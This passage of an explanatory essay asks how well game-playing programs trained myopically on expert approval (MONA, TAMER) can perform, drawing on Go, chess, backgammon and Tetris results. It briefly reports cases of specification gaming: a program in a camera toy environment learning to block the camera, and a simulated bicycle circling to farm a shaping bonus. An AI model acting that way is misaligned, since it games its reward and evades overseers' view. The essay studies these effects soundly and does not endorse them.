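Knowing how strong a partner is may not be enough. Expector's score fell to 44% when Maia was replaced by a weakened Stockfish of about the same strength but a very different style. With models of 23 individual human players, its median score was 53.3%. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how well an engine would do with a human partner. Some anecdotal evidence comes from a related game in which one player names a type of piece and a weaker partner chooses the move. According to Hamade and colleagues, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura said he often picks suboptimal moves there because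 they suit his partner better.

Wu similarly argues that a small advantage from a Go opening matters between strong engines but counts for far less in human games, because the later play varies so much. A professional who sees little reason to choose the engine's top-ranked opening move may be right for games between people.

In training, the remedy is to tell raters who will play the rest of the game after the move they are scoring. Under MONA's strict version of approval, raters imagine finishing the game themselves. Accurate scores would then undervalue some sacrifices, though a learner that always chose the highest-scoring move would still play at least as well as the rater. Under the looser version, raters assume the program will finish the game, so they have to predict the play of a program that may be much stronger than any opponent they have met.

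### Finding out why a score is low

A low score could come from any of these problems, and asking the rater more questions might show which. If the score rises when he estimates the chance of winning instead of judging the move's quality, or when he imagines the program playing on instead of himself, he had been answering a different question from the one intended. If it rises after he plays out ten more moves, he had not looked far enough ahead. Fan Hui quickly changed his mind about move 37 without any of these prompts, which suggests that a familiar rule had misled him.

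A score that stays low through all of this is harder to correct. The rater may have understood the question and seen the continuations but still preferred the wrong positions, because he has never learned how such positions turn out. He would need to learn that from the results of games, either his own or an engine's.

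## How much strength would a player lose if it were trained on expert judgments of its moves?

Even a careful rater will score some moves wrongly, but most of these errors never change what the learner plays. To find the ones that do, we can treat the learner as a player that always chooses the move its rater scores highest. This is an approximation, because a real network chooses among moves with certain probabilities and in most positions has to generalise from scores given in similar positions.

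### Which errors cost anything

Suppose a player has three candidate moves: a conventional one with a true winning chance of 52%, a surprising one with 55% and a poor one with 40%. The expert rater scores the conventional move correctly but puts the surprising one at 45% and the poor one at 42%. A player trained on these ratings therefore chooses the conventional move, and its winning chance is 3 percentage points lower than with the best move. The table also shows how the result changes if one of the numbers is different.

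| Case | True chances (conventional, surprising, poor) | Rater's scores | Learner plays | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater misses a better move | 52, 55, 40 | 52, 45, 42 | conventional | 3 |
| Surprising move is no better | 52, 52, 40 | 52, 45, 42 | conventional | 0 |
| Rater overrates the poor move | 52, 55, 40 | 52, 45, 56 | poor | 15 |

If the surprising move is really worth 52%, the rater still scores it 7 points too low, but the error doesn't make the player weaker. Move 37 was probably close to this case, since KataGo rates several moves there as about equally good.

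The size of the scores doesn't matter either, because the learner's loss depends only on how much worse the rater's top-scored move is than the best move. A rater who gave the three moves 70%, 20% and 10% would be badly wrong about all of them, but the learner would still lose only 3 points.

Overrating a bad move can weaken a player more than underrating a good one. If a rater underrates the best move, the learner loses the difference between that move and the one it plays instead, which is small if the rater recognises another sound move. If the rater ranks a bad move first, the loss depends on how bad that move is. There are also many more bad moves than good ones, which gives random errors more chances to push one to the top. Suppose a Go position has 250 poor moves, each with a 40% chance of winning, and the rater's errors are random with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.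 The most overrated of the 250 will be rated about 54% on average, above the conventional move's 52%.

Professionals don't make errors quite like that, because they can dismiss most of the 250 moves at a glance. But training favours whatever the rater scores highly, so the learner is likely to pick up any bad moves that a professional overrates.

Averaging the judgments of several raters helps if their errors are independent. With 25 such raters, the most overrated poor move would score only about 43%. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, gives averaging as one reason an AI trained on people's answers can do better than those people. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the raters share, such as those caused by a convention against fifth-line shoulder hits.

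### The most that one choice can lose

If every score is within *e* of the truth, one choice loses at most 2*e*. Let Q be a move's true value and S its score, and call the best move *b* and the chosen move *c*. Then

Q(b) − Q(c) = [Q(b) − S(b)] + [S(b) − S(c)] + [S(c) − Q(c)] ≤ e + 0 + e = 2e  (8)

The first bracket is how far the rater underrated the best move, and the last is how far he overrated the chosen one. The middle bracket can't be positive, because the learner chose the move with the highest score.

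The loss can reach this limit. If two moves are worth 55% and 45% and the rater gives both 50%, each score is off by 5 points, but the learner may pick the worse move and lose 10. Usually the loss is much smaller. In the case where the rater misses a better move, *e* is 10, so the limit is 20 points, but the learner loses 3. If a rater scored every move 10 points too low, the learner would still pick the best move and lose nothing.

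The scores need to be this accurate only on average across positions. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) takes the largest scoring error in each position and averages these errors over many positions. If the average is below ε/2, the average loss per choice is at most ε.

### How losses add up over a game

Suppose the opponent is fixed, so that in any given position it always replies in the same way or with the same probabilities. Every position then has a best achievable winning chance against that opponent, V*. Each time the learner moves, this chance falls by whatever the move loses. The opponent's reply may push it up or down, but on average these changes cancel, because the value of a move already allows for all the replies. By the end of the game the chance has become 100% or 0%. On average, then, the learner falls short of the best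 possible result by the sum of its losses:

V*(s₁) − V(s₁) = E[ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T]  (9)

V is the learner's own winning chance, s₁ is the starting position, and ℓ₁ to ℓ_T are the losses on its moves.

This is a case of the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford prove for any two policies. Their version uses a discount factor γ and multiplies the average difference per move by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. A short note on the proof, *Performance Difference Lemma*, leaves the version for a fixed number of moves as an exercise.

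Suppose the best possible play would win 50% of games against a given opponent. A learner that makes 100 moves and loses an average of 0.3 percentage points of win probability on each will win 20%. That drop corresponds to about 240 Elo points, roughly the gap between the grandmasters and the Masters in Bilalić and colleagues' first experiment. Very different kinds of rater could cause a loss of this size.

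| The rater's errors | Loss each time | Times per game | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slightly wrong choice on every move | 0.3 | 100 | 30 |
| Misses a better move | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Puts a poor move at the top | 15 | 2 | 30 |

By this count, approving a poor move once in 50 moves is as harmful as missing a better one in every tenth position.

The losses in (9) add up exactly because they account for the real opponent, unlike KataGo's winning chances for professional games. They are also averages over the learner's actual games, many of which may already be lost, and a player with a 10% chance of winning can't lose another 15 percentage points.

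For (8) to guarantee that a learner lost no more than 30 points over 100 moves, every score would have to be within 0.15 points of the truth. If scores could be off by a full point, the limit on the total loss would be 200 points, which is too high to rule anything out. No human rater is accurate enough to make the guarantee useful, so the only way to find out the actual loss is to train a learner and have it play.

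Testing the rater on other people's games can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a player that follows the rater's scores loses 0.1 points per move in familiar positions and 2 points per move in strange ones. If 1% of positions in professional games are strange, a test on those games would show a loss of about 12 points per 100 moves. If 10% of positions in the learner's own games are strange, it would actually lose 29. Raters who score the learner's own moves will at least see these positions, but a network trained on professional games to predict scores may not.

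### Why the learner can play better than its rater

The learner's strength is limited by how well the rater evaluates moves, and a rater can evaluate moves better than he plays. In Bilalić and colleagues' chess problem, for example, most Masters missed the shorter win, though it looked obvious to experts who had been shown it. A rater choosing his own move considers only the few that occur to him, but a learner can try many others and get a score for each.

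Cunningham attributes this to tacit knowledge, which people use when judging something but can't consciously draw on when producing it. One of his examples is a program that learned to summarise texts from human ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He adds that the comparison isn't quite fair, since the human writers may not have been aiming at what the raters had to reward.

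The learner is certain to match the rater if the scores are correct in a particular sense. Suppose the score for each move is exactly the winning chance if the learner plays that move and the rater then plays the rest of the game. The move that the rater himself would have played then has a score equal to his own winning chance from that position, so the highest-scoring move has at least that score. Putting the rater's policy in place of the best one in the performance difference lemma gives

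V(s₁) − V_rater(s₁) = E[g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T]  (10)

where g₁ to g_T are the amounts by which the learner's moves outscore the moves the rater would have played. None of these gains is negative, so the learner is at least as strong as the rater. The same argument works from any other position. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for MONA and call it one step of improvement over the expert, whereas perfect imitation would be zero steps.

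One step can be a large improvement, because the learner can choose a better move on every turn. If its moves outscore the rater's by 0.2 points on average, it gains 20 points over 100 moves. Against an opponent that beats the rater half the time, the learner would win 70% of games.

With inaccurate scores, the learner can end up weaker than the rater. If the scores are off by up to *e*, each gain in (10) can be as low as −2*e*. Kakade and Langford cite a similar result for a learner that chooses moves by approximate values of positions. If each value is off by up to ε, the learner can fall up to 2γε/(1 − γ) below the policy whose values are approximated, which is 198ε when γ is 0.99.

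An expert can produce scores that are right on average by actually playing on after each move. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) describes an algorithm called AGGREVATE, in which the learner tries an action, the expert finishes the task from there, and the result becomes the action's score. The learner tries these actions in situations it has reached itself, so they include the strange positions that come up in its own games. But the scores then come from results, and the expert no longer has to predict anything.

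### What further steps of improvement need

If a rater scores moves as though the rater would play the rest of the game, the scores can be correct and still keep the learner from its best move. In the earlier example, the sacrifice wins only if the player finds five difficult moves in a row, while the quiet alternative is worth 60% whoever plays on. A rater who finds each difficult move 80% of the time correctly scores the sacrifice at 33%, so the learner plays the quiet move.

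But the learner might have won every game with the sacrifice. After the sacrifice, the correct score for the right follow-up is 41% (0.8⁴), and every other move scores zero. A learner that chooses the highest-scoring move therefore plays the right follow-up, and it finds the other four difficult moves in the same way. The sacrifice's score was too low for this learner because it was based on the rater having to find the moves alone.

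| Who the score assumes will play on | Sacrifice | Quiet move | Learner then plays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rater | 33% | 60% | quiet move |
| The learner after its first round of training | 100% | 60% | sacrifice |

A second step of improvement therefore needs new scores, based on what would happen if the improved learner played on. Policy iteration repeats this cycle, and with exact scores it eventually reaches the best policy. Under MONA's looser version of approval, a human rater could try to do the same by predicting how the learner will play. That gets harder with every round, because the learner's play moves further from anything the rater knows. The rater would also have to score the follow-ups to a sacrifice that the learner has so far avoided. Playing the games out would give the right scores, but training on them would be outcome-based training again.

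The learner could also look several moves ahead and use the rater's scores only for the positions at the end of each line. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that choosing moves this way has worked much better in practice than one-step improvement, especially in programs that use tree search. In the example, a search that reached the end of all five difficult moves would find the win even if the rater scored the sacrifice at 33%.

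Looking further ahead doesn't always help, though. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which a learner that counts only the next reward happens to take the best path and earns 91, while one that counts two rewards earns −91. In their toy environment with the camera, a longer horizon compensated for inaccurate approvals but also made the program more likely to block the camera.

Repeated training on approximate scores can also make the learner worse. A learner that switches completely to the highest-scoring moves is sure to improve only if those moves are better in every position. Kakade and Langford suggest a more cautious method, in which the learner usually plays the move its old policy would choose and only sometimes the highest-scoring one. It can then improve even if the new moves are better only on average. The method stops when the remaining improvement is too small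 to distinguish from errors in the scores, so more accurate scores let it continue for longer.

### Adding scores to results instead of replacing them

So far the scores have been the learner's only guide. Designers can also add them to the reward for the result, a practice known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this without changing which policy is best. Each position gets a number Φ, called its potential, which can be the rater's score for that position. For a move that leads from position *s* to position *s′*, the training adds

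F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)  (11)

to the reward. The best policy stays the same even if the rater's scores are bad. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of addition may change it, unless the designers know more about the task.

Légal's mate shows why this works. We can treat the score that each move got from the rater who saw only a lost queen as the potential of the position it led to. The potential is 0 at the starting position, and also at the final one because the game is over. The discount factor is 1.

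| White's move | Potential afterwards | Addition to the reward | Reward from the game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | +0.1 | 0 each | 0 |
| 5, knight takes pawn | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 6, bishop gives check | +1 | +1.9 | 0 |
| 7, knight gives mate | 0 | −1.0 | +1 |
| Total | | 0 | +1 |

The rater's mistake takes 1.0 away from the sacrifice, but the next move gets it back, so the total is the same as it would be without him. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, the additions over a whole game sum to −Φ of the starting position, however the learner plays. The rater can even change his mind during training, provided that each later subtraction uses the score that was added earlier.

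*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the potential at the end of the game has to be zero, or the additions may not cancel. If a rater's high scores for elegant drawn positions still counted after the game, the learner might prefer an elegant draw to an ugly win. Other kinds of bonus can be worse. A chess program that earned a little extra for every check could learn to keep giving checks when it could have given mate. Something similar happened in a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle, where the program rode in circles to keep collecting a bonus meant to guide it to a goal.

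Farquhar and colleagues describe MONA's approval as a kind of reward shaping, but the guarantee does not protect a myopic learner from a rater's errors, because it depends on later rewards counting towards earlier moves. A myopic learner would subtract 1.0 for the knight move and never add the 1.9 that follows, so it would avoid the sacrifice. Setting γ to 0 in (11) to match myopic training leaves only −Φ(s), which is the same for every move in the position and so can't mislead or guide the learner.

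When results do count, the rater's scores act as a first guess. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common learning methods, adding potentials has the same effect on learning as using them as the initial value estimates. Good scores can save the learner a lot of time, and results can correct bad ones if the learner keeps trying moves the rater scored low.

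The corrections can be slow. A learner needs about 90 games with each move to distinguish a move that wins 55% of games from one that wins 40% with reasonable confidence (a difference of two standard errors). It needs about 2,200 games with each to distinguish the surprising move's 55% from the conventional move's 52%, and for much of that time its estimate may still be lower for the surprising move.

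## What happened when game programs were trained on judgments instead of results?

Calculations like these depend on invented raters. Since the 1980s, researchers have also trained real game programs on people's judgments, and some of these researchers trained comparable programs on results. Some of the programs trained on judgments learned from an expert's scores, as in foresight-based evaluation, while others copied an expert's moves. Expert scores are much rarer than records of expert moves because scoring moves is slow.

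### An expert scores backgammon moves

In backgammon, two players race 15 checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points, and the dice limit where the checkers can go. Landing on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the far end of the board, and two checkers on a point keep the opponent off it. The first player to take all their checkers off the board wins. The dice create hundreds of possible continuations at every turn, so early programs could not search far ahead and had to judge a position by its general features, much as people do.

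Tesauro and Sejnowski, in *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, trained a network on scores that Gerald Tesauro, a strong player, gave to individual moves. For 3,202 positions, each with a dice roll, he scored moves from −100 (worst) to +100 (best). He left most legal moves unscored because there were too many. A network that never saw those moves might not have learned that most of them are bad, so the researchers occasionally included one in the training with a random score between −65 and +35. During play, the network scored every legal move and the program played the one with the highest score, like the learner in the earlier calculations.

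The best network won 59% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program that human experts beat about 75% of the time. Networks trained without the random scores won 45%. Networks given only the raw position, without hand-made features such as how exposed the lone checkers were, won 41%. Halving the number of scored positions made little difference.

Tesauro also played 20 games against one of these networks and lost 11–9, which he and Sejnowski attributed to the network's lucky dice. The network made at least one serious blunder, comparable to giving away a piece in chess, in 9 of the games. It won 5 of those 9, when normally it would have won one or two. Correcting for this luck gives it 7 or 8 wins out of 20, or 35–40%.

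The network was therefore weaker than Tesauro, whose judgments it had learned. Some of its blunders were obvious, and he would presumably have scored them very low if they had come up in his 3,202 positions. Its main weakness was probably that it extended his scores poorly to new positions, rather than that the scores were wrong.

Tesauro, in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, then argued that experts naturally choose a move by comparing a few candidates rather than by scoring each one. He recorded his preferred moves in 400 games he played against himself, and trained networks to rank each chosen move above every alternative. This is closer to copying than to scoring, because the data don't record how much worse the alternatives were.

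| Training method | Wins against Gammontool | Wins against Tesauro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring moves one at a time | 59% (500 games) | 35% (100 games) |
| Comparing the chosen move with each alternative | 64% (2,000 games) | 42% (400 games) |

The gain against Gammontool is about twice its standard error and the gain against Tesauro is 1.3 times, so chance could explain part of the difference. The older network made an atrocious blunder in about every other game, and the new ones blundered less often and less badly. Tesauro thought dropping the random scores might have contributed to this.

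Tesauro's next program, Neurogammon, also learned from recorded expert games. It won all five of its matches in London and became the first learning program to win a tournament (Tesauro, 1989, *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad*).

### The same kind of network, trained on results

Tesauro, in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, trained networks on the results of games they played against themselves. Each network started with random weights and estimated White's chance of winning from each position. After every move, the training changed the weights by

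w_{t+1} − w_t = α (Y_{t+1} − Y_t) · Σ λ^{t−k} ∇Y_k, summed over k = 1 to t  (12)

Y_t is the estimate for position *t*, *w* stands for the network's weights and α is a small step size. Changing the weights in the direction of the gradient ∇Y_k raises the estimate for position *k*. If the estimate rises from one position to the next, the training raises the earlier estimates too. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly this effect fades for older positions. At the end of the game, the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) replaces Y_{t+1}.

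Suppose White wins a very short game with three positions, which the network rates at 0.50, 0.55 and 0.70. The table shows how strongly training pushes each estimate upwards, leaving out α.

| Position | Estimate | Push if λ = 0 | Push if λ = 0.7 | Push if λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

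Training pulls every estimate directly towards the result when λ is 1, but only towards the next estimate when λ is 0. At 0, the result therefore takes several games to affect the estimate for the first position. Tesauro used 0.7. At that setting, the network's own estimates act as a kind of rater during the game, but the results keep correcting them.

For comparison, he also trained networks on the moves he preferred in more than 15,000 positions. These networks received the same description of the board as the others, and neither kind had hand-made features. Each test consisted of 10,000 games.

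| | Trained on expert's choices | Trained on results of self-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best network's wins against Gammontool | 59.4% | 66.2% |
| Wins when the two best networks met | 45% | 55% |

With so many games, luck can't explain the difference. But the two kinds of training also used very different amounts of data. The best self-taught network learned from 200,000 games, which at 50 to 60 moves each means at least ten million positions. An expert who spent one minute on each of ten million positions and worked eight hours every day would need 57 years. The experiment therefore compares a limited supply of good judgments with a nearly unlimited supply of results. (The expert's positions also left out the final race, when the two sides can no longer hit or block each other, so Gammontool's method played that phase for both sides in the tests of those networks.)

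Both networks won less often against Gammontool than human experts do. The expert-trained network was still far from learning everything its teacher knew, so its result provides little evidence of how much the teacher's mistakes harmed its play.

The expert-trained networks chose the expert's move more often than the self-taught networks did in a separate set of test positions, but they won fewer games. Tesauro suggests that this was because they had learned his blocking style, which often led to complicated positions they could not evaluate, so a move that was good for him could be bad for them. The self-taught networks preferred to run and hit, and they had practised the positions that followed.

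Tesauro then gave a larger self-taught network the same hand-made features that Neurogammon used. After playing more than 300,000 games against itself, the network won 73% of its games against Gammontool and nearly 60% against Neurogammon.

### How TD-Gammon changed expert play

This program became TD-Gammon. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports its results against some of the world's best players. The table lists the results in points because the stakes in backgammon can rise during a game.

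| Version | Opponents | Games | Net result for TD-Gammon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 points |
| 2.0 | Several top players | 38 | −7 points |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 point |

Version 2.0 had much more training than 1.0 and also searched a little way ahead, so the improvement did not come only from training on results. These matches are also too short to rank players precisely in a game with dice. Robertie, a former world champion, judged that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans.

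TD-Gammon also contradicted an old rule about openings. For about 30 years, nearly all experts who began with a 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 used the 1 to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. This move, called slotting, leaves the checker exposed but gains a strong position if the opponent misses it. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis by TD-Gammon in which slotting came out worse than splitting, or using the 1 to separate the two rearmost checkers. A few top players won tournaments with splitting, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments.

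An opening roll can't be a double, which leaves 15 equally likely combinations. The rule about slotting covered three of them, so it applied to one game in five. This is a stronger case of expert misjudgment than move 37 because experts had ranked two particular moves for decades and reversed their ranking after the program did. A program trained on experts' scores in 1990 would have learned to slot.

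The evidence against slotting came from rollouts, in which a program plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls and averages the results. TD-Gammon played both sides, so a weakness in its play could have distorted the comparison. The tournament wins are independent of that weakness, but they are few and depended partly on luck. Still, Tesauro reports that experts had found rollouts reliable for most positions, even when much weaker programs played them.

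In the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a double 4 and made the obvious play, and three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon rated a different play higher, one that used half of the roll to bring up the two rearmost checkers. In its rollouts, that play scored nearly a tenth of a point better. A team of expert raters would have agreed on the play that was worse by that measure.

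TD-Gammon's estimates were often off by a tenth of a point or more, which was larger than many of the differences between good and bad moves. It could still choose well because different moves from the same roll lead to similar positions, so its estimates for them were off by about the same amount. These shared errors canceled out when it compared moves.

### Scoring Tetris moves as the program makes them

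Tesauro scored moves in positions collected beforehand, whereas Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) had people rate a program's own moves as it played. In their method, TAMER, the trainer presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The program learns to predict these ratings and chooses the action it expects to be rated highest, without considering the ratings that later actions might earn. It never receives the game's score as a reward. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects, so the program doesn't have to work out which actions across the whole game led to the result. TAMER is essentially myopic training with human approval, and it was published 16 years before MONA.

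Knox and Stone tested their training method on Tetris, a computer game in which the player places falling pieces and each complete row disappears. Nine people trained programs after two practice runs each. The trainers were told in their instructions that the real session would last about 15 minutes. Knox and Stone compared the average number of lines cleared with published figures for programs that had learned from the game's own score.

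| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Best lines per game | Games needed to reach the best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAMER, with human ratings | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| A value-learning method (RRL-KBR) | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method with reinforcement learning | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The best Tetris program trained on results cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines as TAMER, but the human ratings explain only part of that gap. Most trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the program further. They also weren't chosen for their skill at Tetris, and at least a quarter of them couldn't program a computer.

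The programs also differed in how they learned. The two best tried out many complete policies and kept those that cleared the most lines. TAMER adjusted its weights after each move, and methods that work this way did badly even when they learned from the game's score. Knox and Stone could get one of them, Sarsa, to clear only about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games. For methods of this kind, human ratings worked better than the score.

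Ratings of single moves might also be too coarse for play at the highest level. On a standard board ten squares wide, clearing 586,103 lines takes about 1.5 million pieces. At one piece per second, watching one game would take a trainer 17 days. In most positions, a policy that lasts that long can differ only very slightly from one that lasts half as long. No person could see that difference in individual moves, but counting lines over whole games measures it automatically.

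Knox and Stone also ran a fairer comparison, on a task called Mountain Car. A car in a valley can't climb the hill directly, so it has to drive back and forth to build momentum. Driving away from the goal is a small sacrifice, and people understand why it helps. Nineteen people trained TAMER programs, and Knox and Stone compared these programs with Sarsa, which used the same kind of model but learned from the task's reward. In the first five attempts, TAMER did better than a version of Sarsa tuned for 20 attempts, and after that the two did about equally well. With the five worst trainers, TAMER did somewhat worse.

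*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used human feedback to train a deep neural network to play the Atari game Bowling. After 15 minutes of feedback, the program often scored higher than its trainer. Several methods that learned from the game's score had reached only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270 after days of training.

Bowling is an easy case for human raters, though. A trainer may know where the ball should go but lack the timing to send it there. Warnell and colleagues also applied each rating to what the program had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, so a trainer could have watched the ball for a while before pressing a key. Some ratings may therefore have reflected results rather than foresight.

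### Copying professionals at Go

DeepMind's 2017 paper *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* compares AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned only from games against itself, with a network of the same design that learned to predict moves in human games. The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero played better. Tesauro's backgammon networks had shown the same pattern 25 years earlier.

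Neither Go network learned from human scores of moves, so the comparison shows only that copying people can produce a weaker player than learning from results. Raters might have approved of many of AlphaGo Zero's moves that they would not have played themselves.

In *A ceiling for human expertise*, the blogger Gavin Leech drew a broader conclusion from the same paper. AlphaGo Zero's network gave its highest probability to the professional's move in only about 50% of positions. Because the program was far stronger than any human, he inferred that even the best professionals make suboptimal moves at least half the time. He reasoned that experts in more complicated fields should do no better, since Go's simple rules and quick feedback make it unusually well suited to learning.

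The 50% figure doesn't support "at least". Some moves that differ from the program's choice are just as good, as with the professional moves that KataGo graded. Even if the network's first choice were always one of the best moves, professionals would make suboptimal moves *at most* half the time, and possibly much less.

Perfect players can disagree often. Suppose 40% of positions have a single best move, and the other 60% have three equally good ones. If two perfect players each choose at random among the best moves, they agree in 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 60% of positions. They disagree in the other 40% without either making a mistake.

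The figure also comes from the network alone, without search, and AlphaZero's network alone misjudged the pawn sacrifice in "Exactly how to attack". If AlphaGo Zero's network is sometimes wrong too, how often it disagrees with professionals is not a strict upper or lower bound on how often they err.

Human moves are also hard to predict. Even the first AlphaGo's network trained to predict them failed on 43%, though those moves came from games on an online server and not between professionals. This suggests that much of AlphaGo Zero's disagreement with human moves came from ordinary variety in play.

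In the comments on his post, Leech accepts that human players may have goals besides winning. He also calls it a big problem that his argument treats a game as a set of independent moves. A rate of disagreement also doesn't measure how much a player loses by choosing a different move. In the two games that Shin Jin-seo won against KataGo, his moves lost him very little on average, however often KataGo would have chosen differently.

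### Learning from a much stronger rater, or a weaker one

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) replaced the human rater with a chess engine, Stockfish. They trained a network on the scores Stockfish gives to individual moves rather than on the results of games. The network reached grandmaster level in online blitz (very fast chess) without any search of its own.

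Scores for single moves can therefore contain enough information to train a network to play very strongly. But these scores came from Stockfish, which is far stronger than any person and looks ahead to score each move, so they were unusually accurate. The network also had scores for an enormous number of moves, whereas Tesauro could not score all the moves in 3,202 positions. The network's success therefore doesn't show whether human scores are good enough. Even with these advantages, it played at grandmaster level, which is far below Stockfish's.

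*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) used chess puzzles, among other tasks, to study training by a teacher weaker than the pupil could be. A small language model learned to solve puzzles and then labelled new ones with its answers, including its mistakes. A larger model trained on those labels. When the two models were fairly close in ability, the larger one closed a good part of the gap between its teacher's performance and what it could achieve when trained on correct answers. When the teacher was much weaker, the larger model closed very little of the gap.

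The larger model was again copying, because its labels were moves rather than scores. It had also seen chess games in its earlier training, so it may have recognised good moves that its teacher missed. A model that starts with random weights has no such knowledge. The result still suggests that a model can avoid copying some of its teacher's mistakes, though less easily when the teacher is much weaker.

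### A Go program with an amateur as its rater

None of these experiments trained a modern network from scratch on a mediocre player's scores and then measured how far it got. In his 2025 interview with David Lindner, Filan proposed doing this at Go. The rater would be an ordinary Go program about as strong as a 5-dan amateur, who is good but much weaker than a professional. The program's estimate of who is winning would provide the approval for each move:

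rᴬ(s, a) = V(s′) − V(s)  (13)

V is the amateur-level estimate, *s* is the position before the move and *s′* is the position after it. V(*s*) is the same whichever move the learner picks, so the learner should prefer the move that leads to the position with the highest V.

A simple first version of the experiment therefore needs no training. A program could list every legal move, look up V for each resulting position and play the move with the highest V. This is the policy that myopic training is meant to produce. A trained network might be stronger or weaker than this program, because it generalises from the scores and may smooth out some of their errors, but this version would show roughly what to expect. Lindner and Filan both thought a full version would be possible with open-source programs, although Filan expected it to need a lot of computing power.

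If V came from a network that had learned from the results of games, as AlphaGo's value network did, the learner would be training indirectly on results. A stricter test would train V on estimates from 5-dan amateurs. V would then have fewer scores to learn from, so it might make the kind of blunders that Tesauro's first network made.

The learner would also have to play without search, at least at first, because any strength it gained from search would not come from the amateur's judgment. Filan suggested a separate version in which the *rater* looks some way ahead before scoring, which would show how much playing a move forward helps the rater.

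| Strength of the learner | Likely explanation | What to check next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker than the amateur | It has found bad moves that the amateur overrates | Whether scores for more of its own positions correct this |
| About equal | Better choices and misjudged moves roughly cancel | Which errors cost the most points |
| Clearly stronger, but below top professionals | The amateur judges better than he plays, but his misconceptions remain | Whether a stronger rater raises the level by as much again |
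| Stronger than top professionals | Even a mediocre player's foresight can train a superhuman one | Whether V contains information from results |

Lindner expects that myopic training with a good approval signal could reach a significantly superhuman level, although the learner would miss some exceptionally good moves. He did not predict how strong a learner trained on a 5-dan amateur's scores would become. Tesauro's networks and the chess network trained on Stockfish's scores remained weaker than their teachers, while the Atari bowlers often surpassed theirs. The earlier board-game results don't rule out a higher level, since Tesauro's networks were tiny and Stockfish left very little room for improvement.

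Answering the question would require running the experiment with raters of several strengths. If training on a 1-dan's scores produced a 3-dan program, and training on a 5-dan's scores produced a 7-dan program, a professional's scores might well produce one stronger than any human. If the gain shrank as the raters got stronger, it could disappear before it reached the top professionals, whose remaining errors are ones their peers also miss.

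## Would refusing moves that experts cannot foresee also prevent harmful plans?

When raters mark down a Go move that would have won more games, the learner loses strength and gets nothing in return, because the rules define winning exactly. In most other work, somebody has to write the reward, and a plan may score highly only because the reward is wrong. A learner that never picks up such a plan loses nothing anyone wanted. People therefore use move 37 to support opposite conclusions, either that raters suppress good ideas or that they stop plans nobody could have checked.

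### A ceiling set by the rater

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI systems should learn from results because human raters hold them back. Silver was the first author of the AlphaGo and AlphaZero papers. Sutton is a Turing Award winner and Silver's former doctoral supervisor, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. They object to foresight-based evaluation, which they call human prejudgement, where an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing its consequences. It "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", they write, because "the agent cannot discover better strategies that are underappreciated by the human rater."

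Taken literally, this limits an agent to the best strategy that raters can appreciate, which may be far better than any they could find. Later in the essay, Silver and Sutton make a stronger claim, that agents trained on human feedback "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". That doesn't follow, because a rater can recognise a good idea that nobody has had before. David Lindner told Filan that he often reads a student's research proposal and thinks somebody should definitely do it, though he would never have come up with it himself. He expects that an AI trained on his feedback could become much better at research than he is, and better still with stronger researchers as raters.

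His example shows that a supervisor can enjoy a proposal and find it convincing, but not how often the proposals he likes turn out well or how many good ones he turns down. A learner's strength would depend on those numbers, and nobody has measured them for research as Shin and colleagues did for Go openings.

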